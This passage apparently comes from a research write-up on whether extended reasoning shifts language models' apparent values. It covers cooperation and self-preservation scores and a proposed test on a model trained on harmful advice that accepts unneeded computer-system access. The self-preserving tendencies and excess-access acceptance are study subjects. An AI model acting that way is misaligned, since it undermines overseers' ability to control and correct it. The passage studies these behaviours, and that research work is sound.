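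| o3-mini | tokens contributed, out of 20 | 9.28 | 12.57 | more cooperative |

Thinking does not shift these models' apparent values in a consistent direction. It made them more cooperative in one case and less cooperative in two, and more self-preserving in one case and less so in two. Extra thinking can also push an ideal agent's choices in either direction while its utilities stay fixed, so these mixed results alone don't count against goal invariance.

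A definition of values can also rule out in advance that reasoning changes them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as the stable preferences underlying its judgements, and treats weights, prompts and written reasoning as three influences on how the model expresses them. On that definition, a different answer after reasoning is a different expression of the same values. The weights stay fixed during reasoning, but the experiments would need to show whether they contain one stable set of preferences.

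Only some of the experiments can distinguish between the explanations. The grade predictions can identify a worsened estimate because there is a correct answer and supplying the missing facts repaired the error. Kaplan's filler test tests for a trained habit by keeping a reasoning phase but removing its content. None of the experiments isolates a change of utility, and none gives a fresh copy of the model the facts that longer reasoning uncovered.

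Kaplan's questions would suit that test because refusing unneeded access to a computer system requires few facts that a quick answer could miss. Researchers could give those facts to a copy of the model trained on 75% harmful advice. If it still accepted the access, they could then give it the full reasoning, including the judgements about what matters, and see whether those judgements changed its answer.
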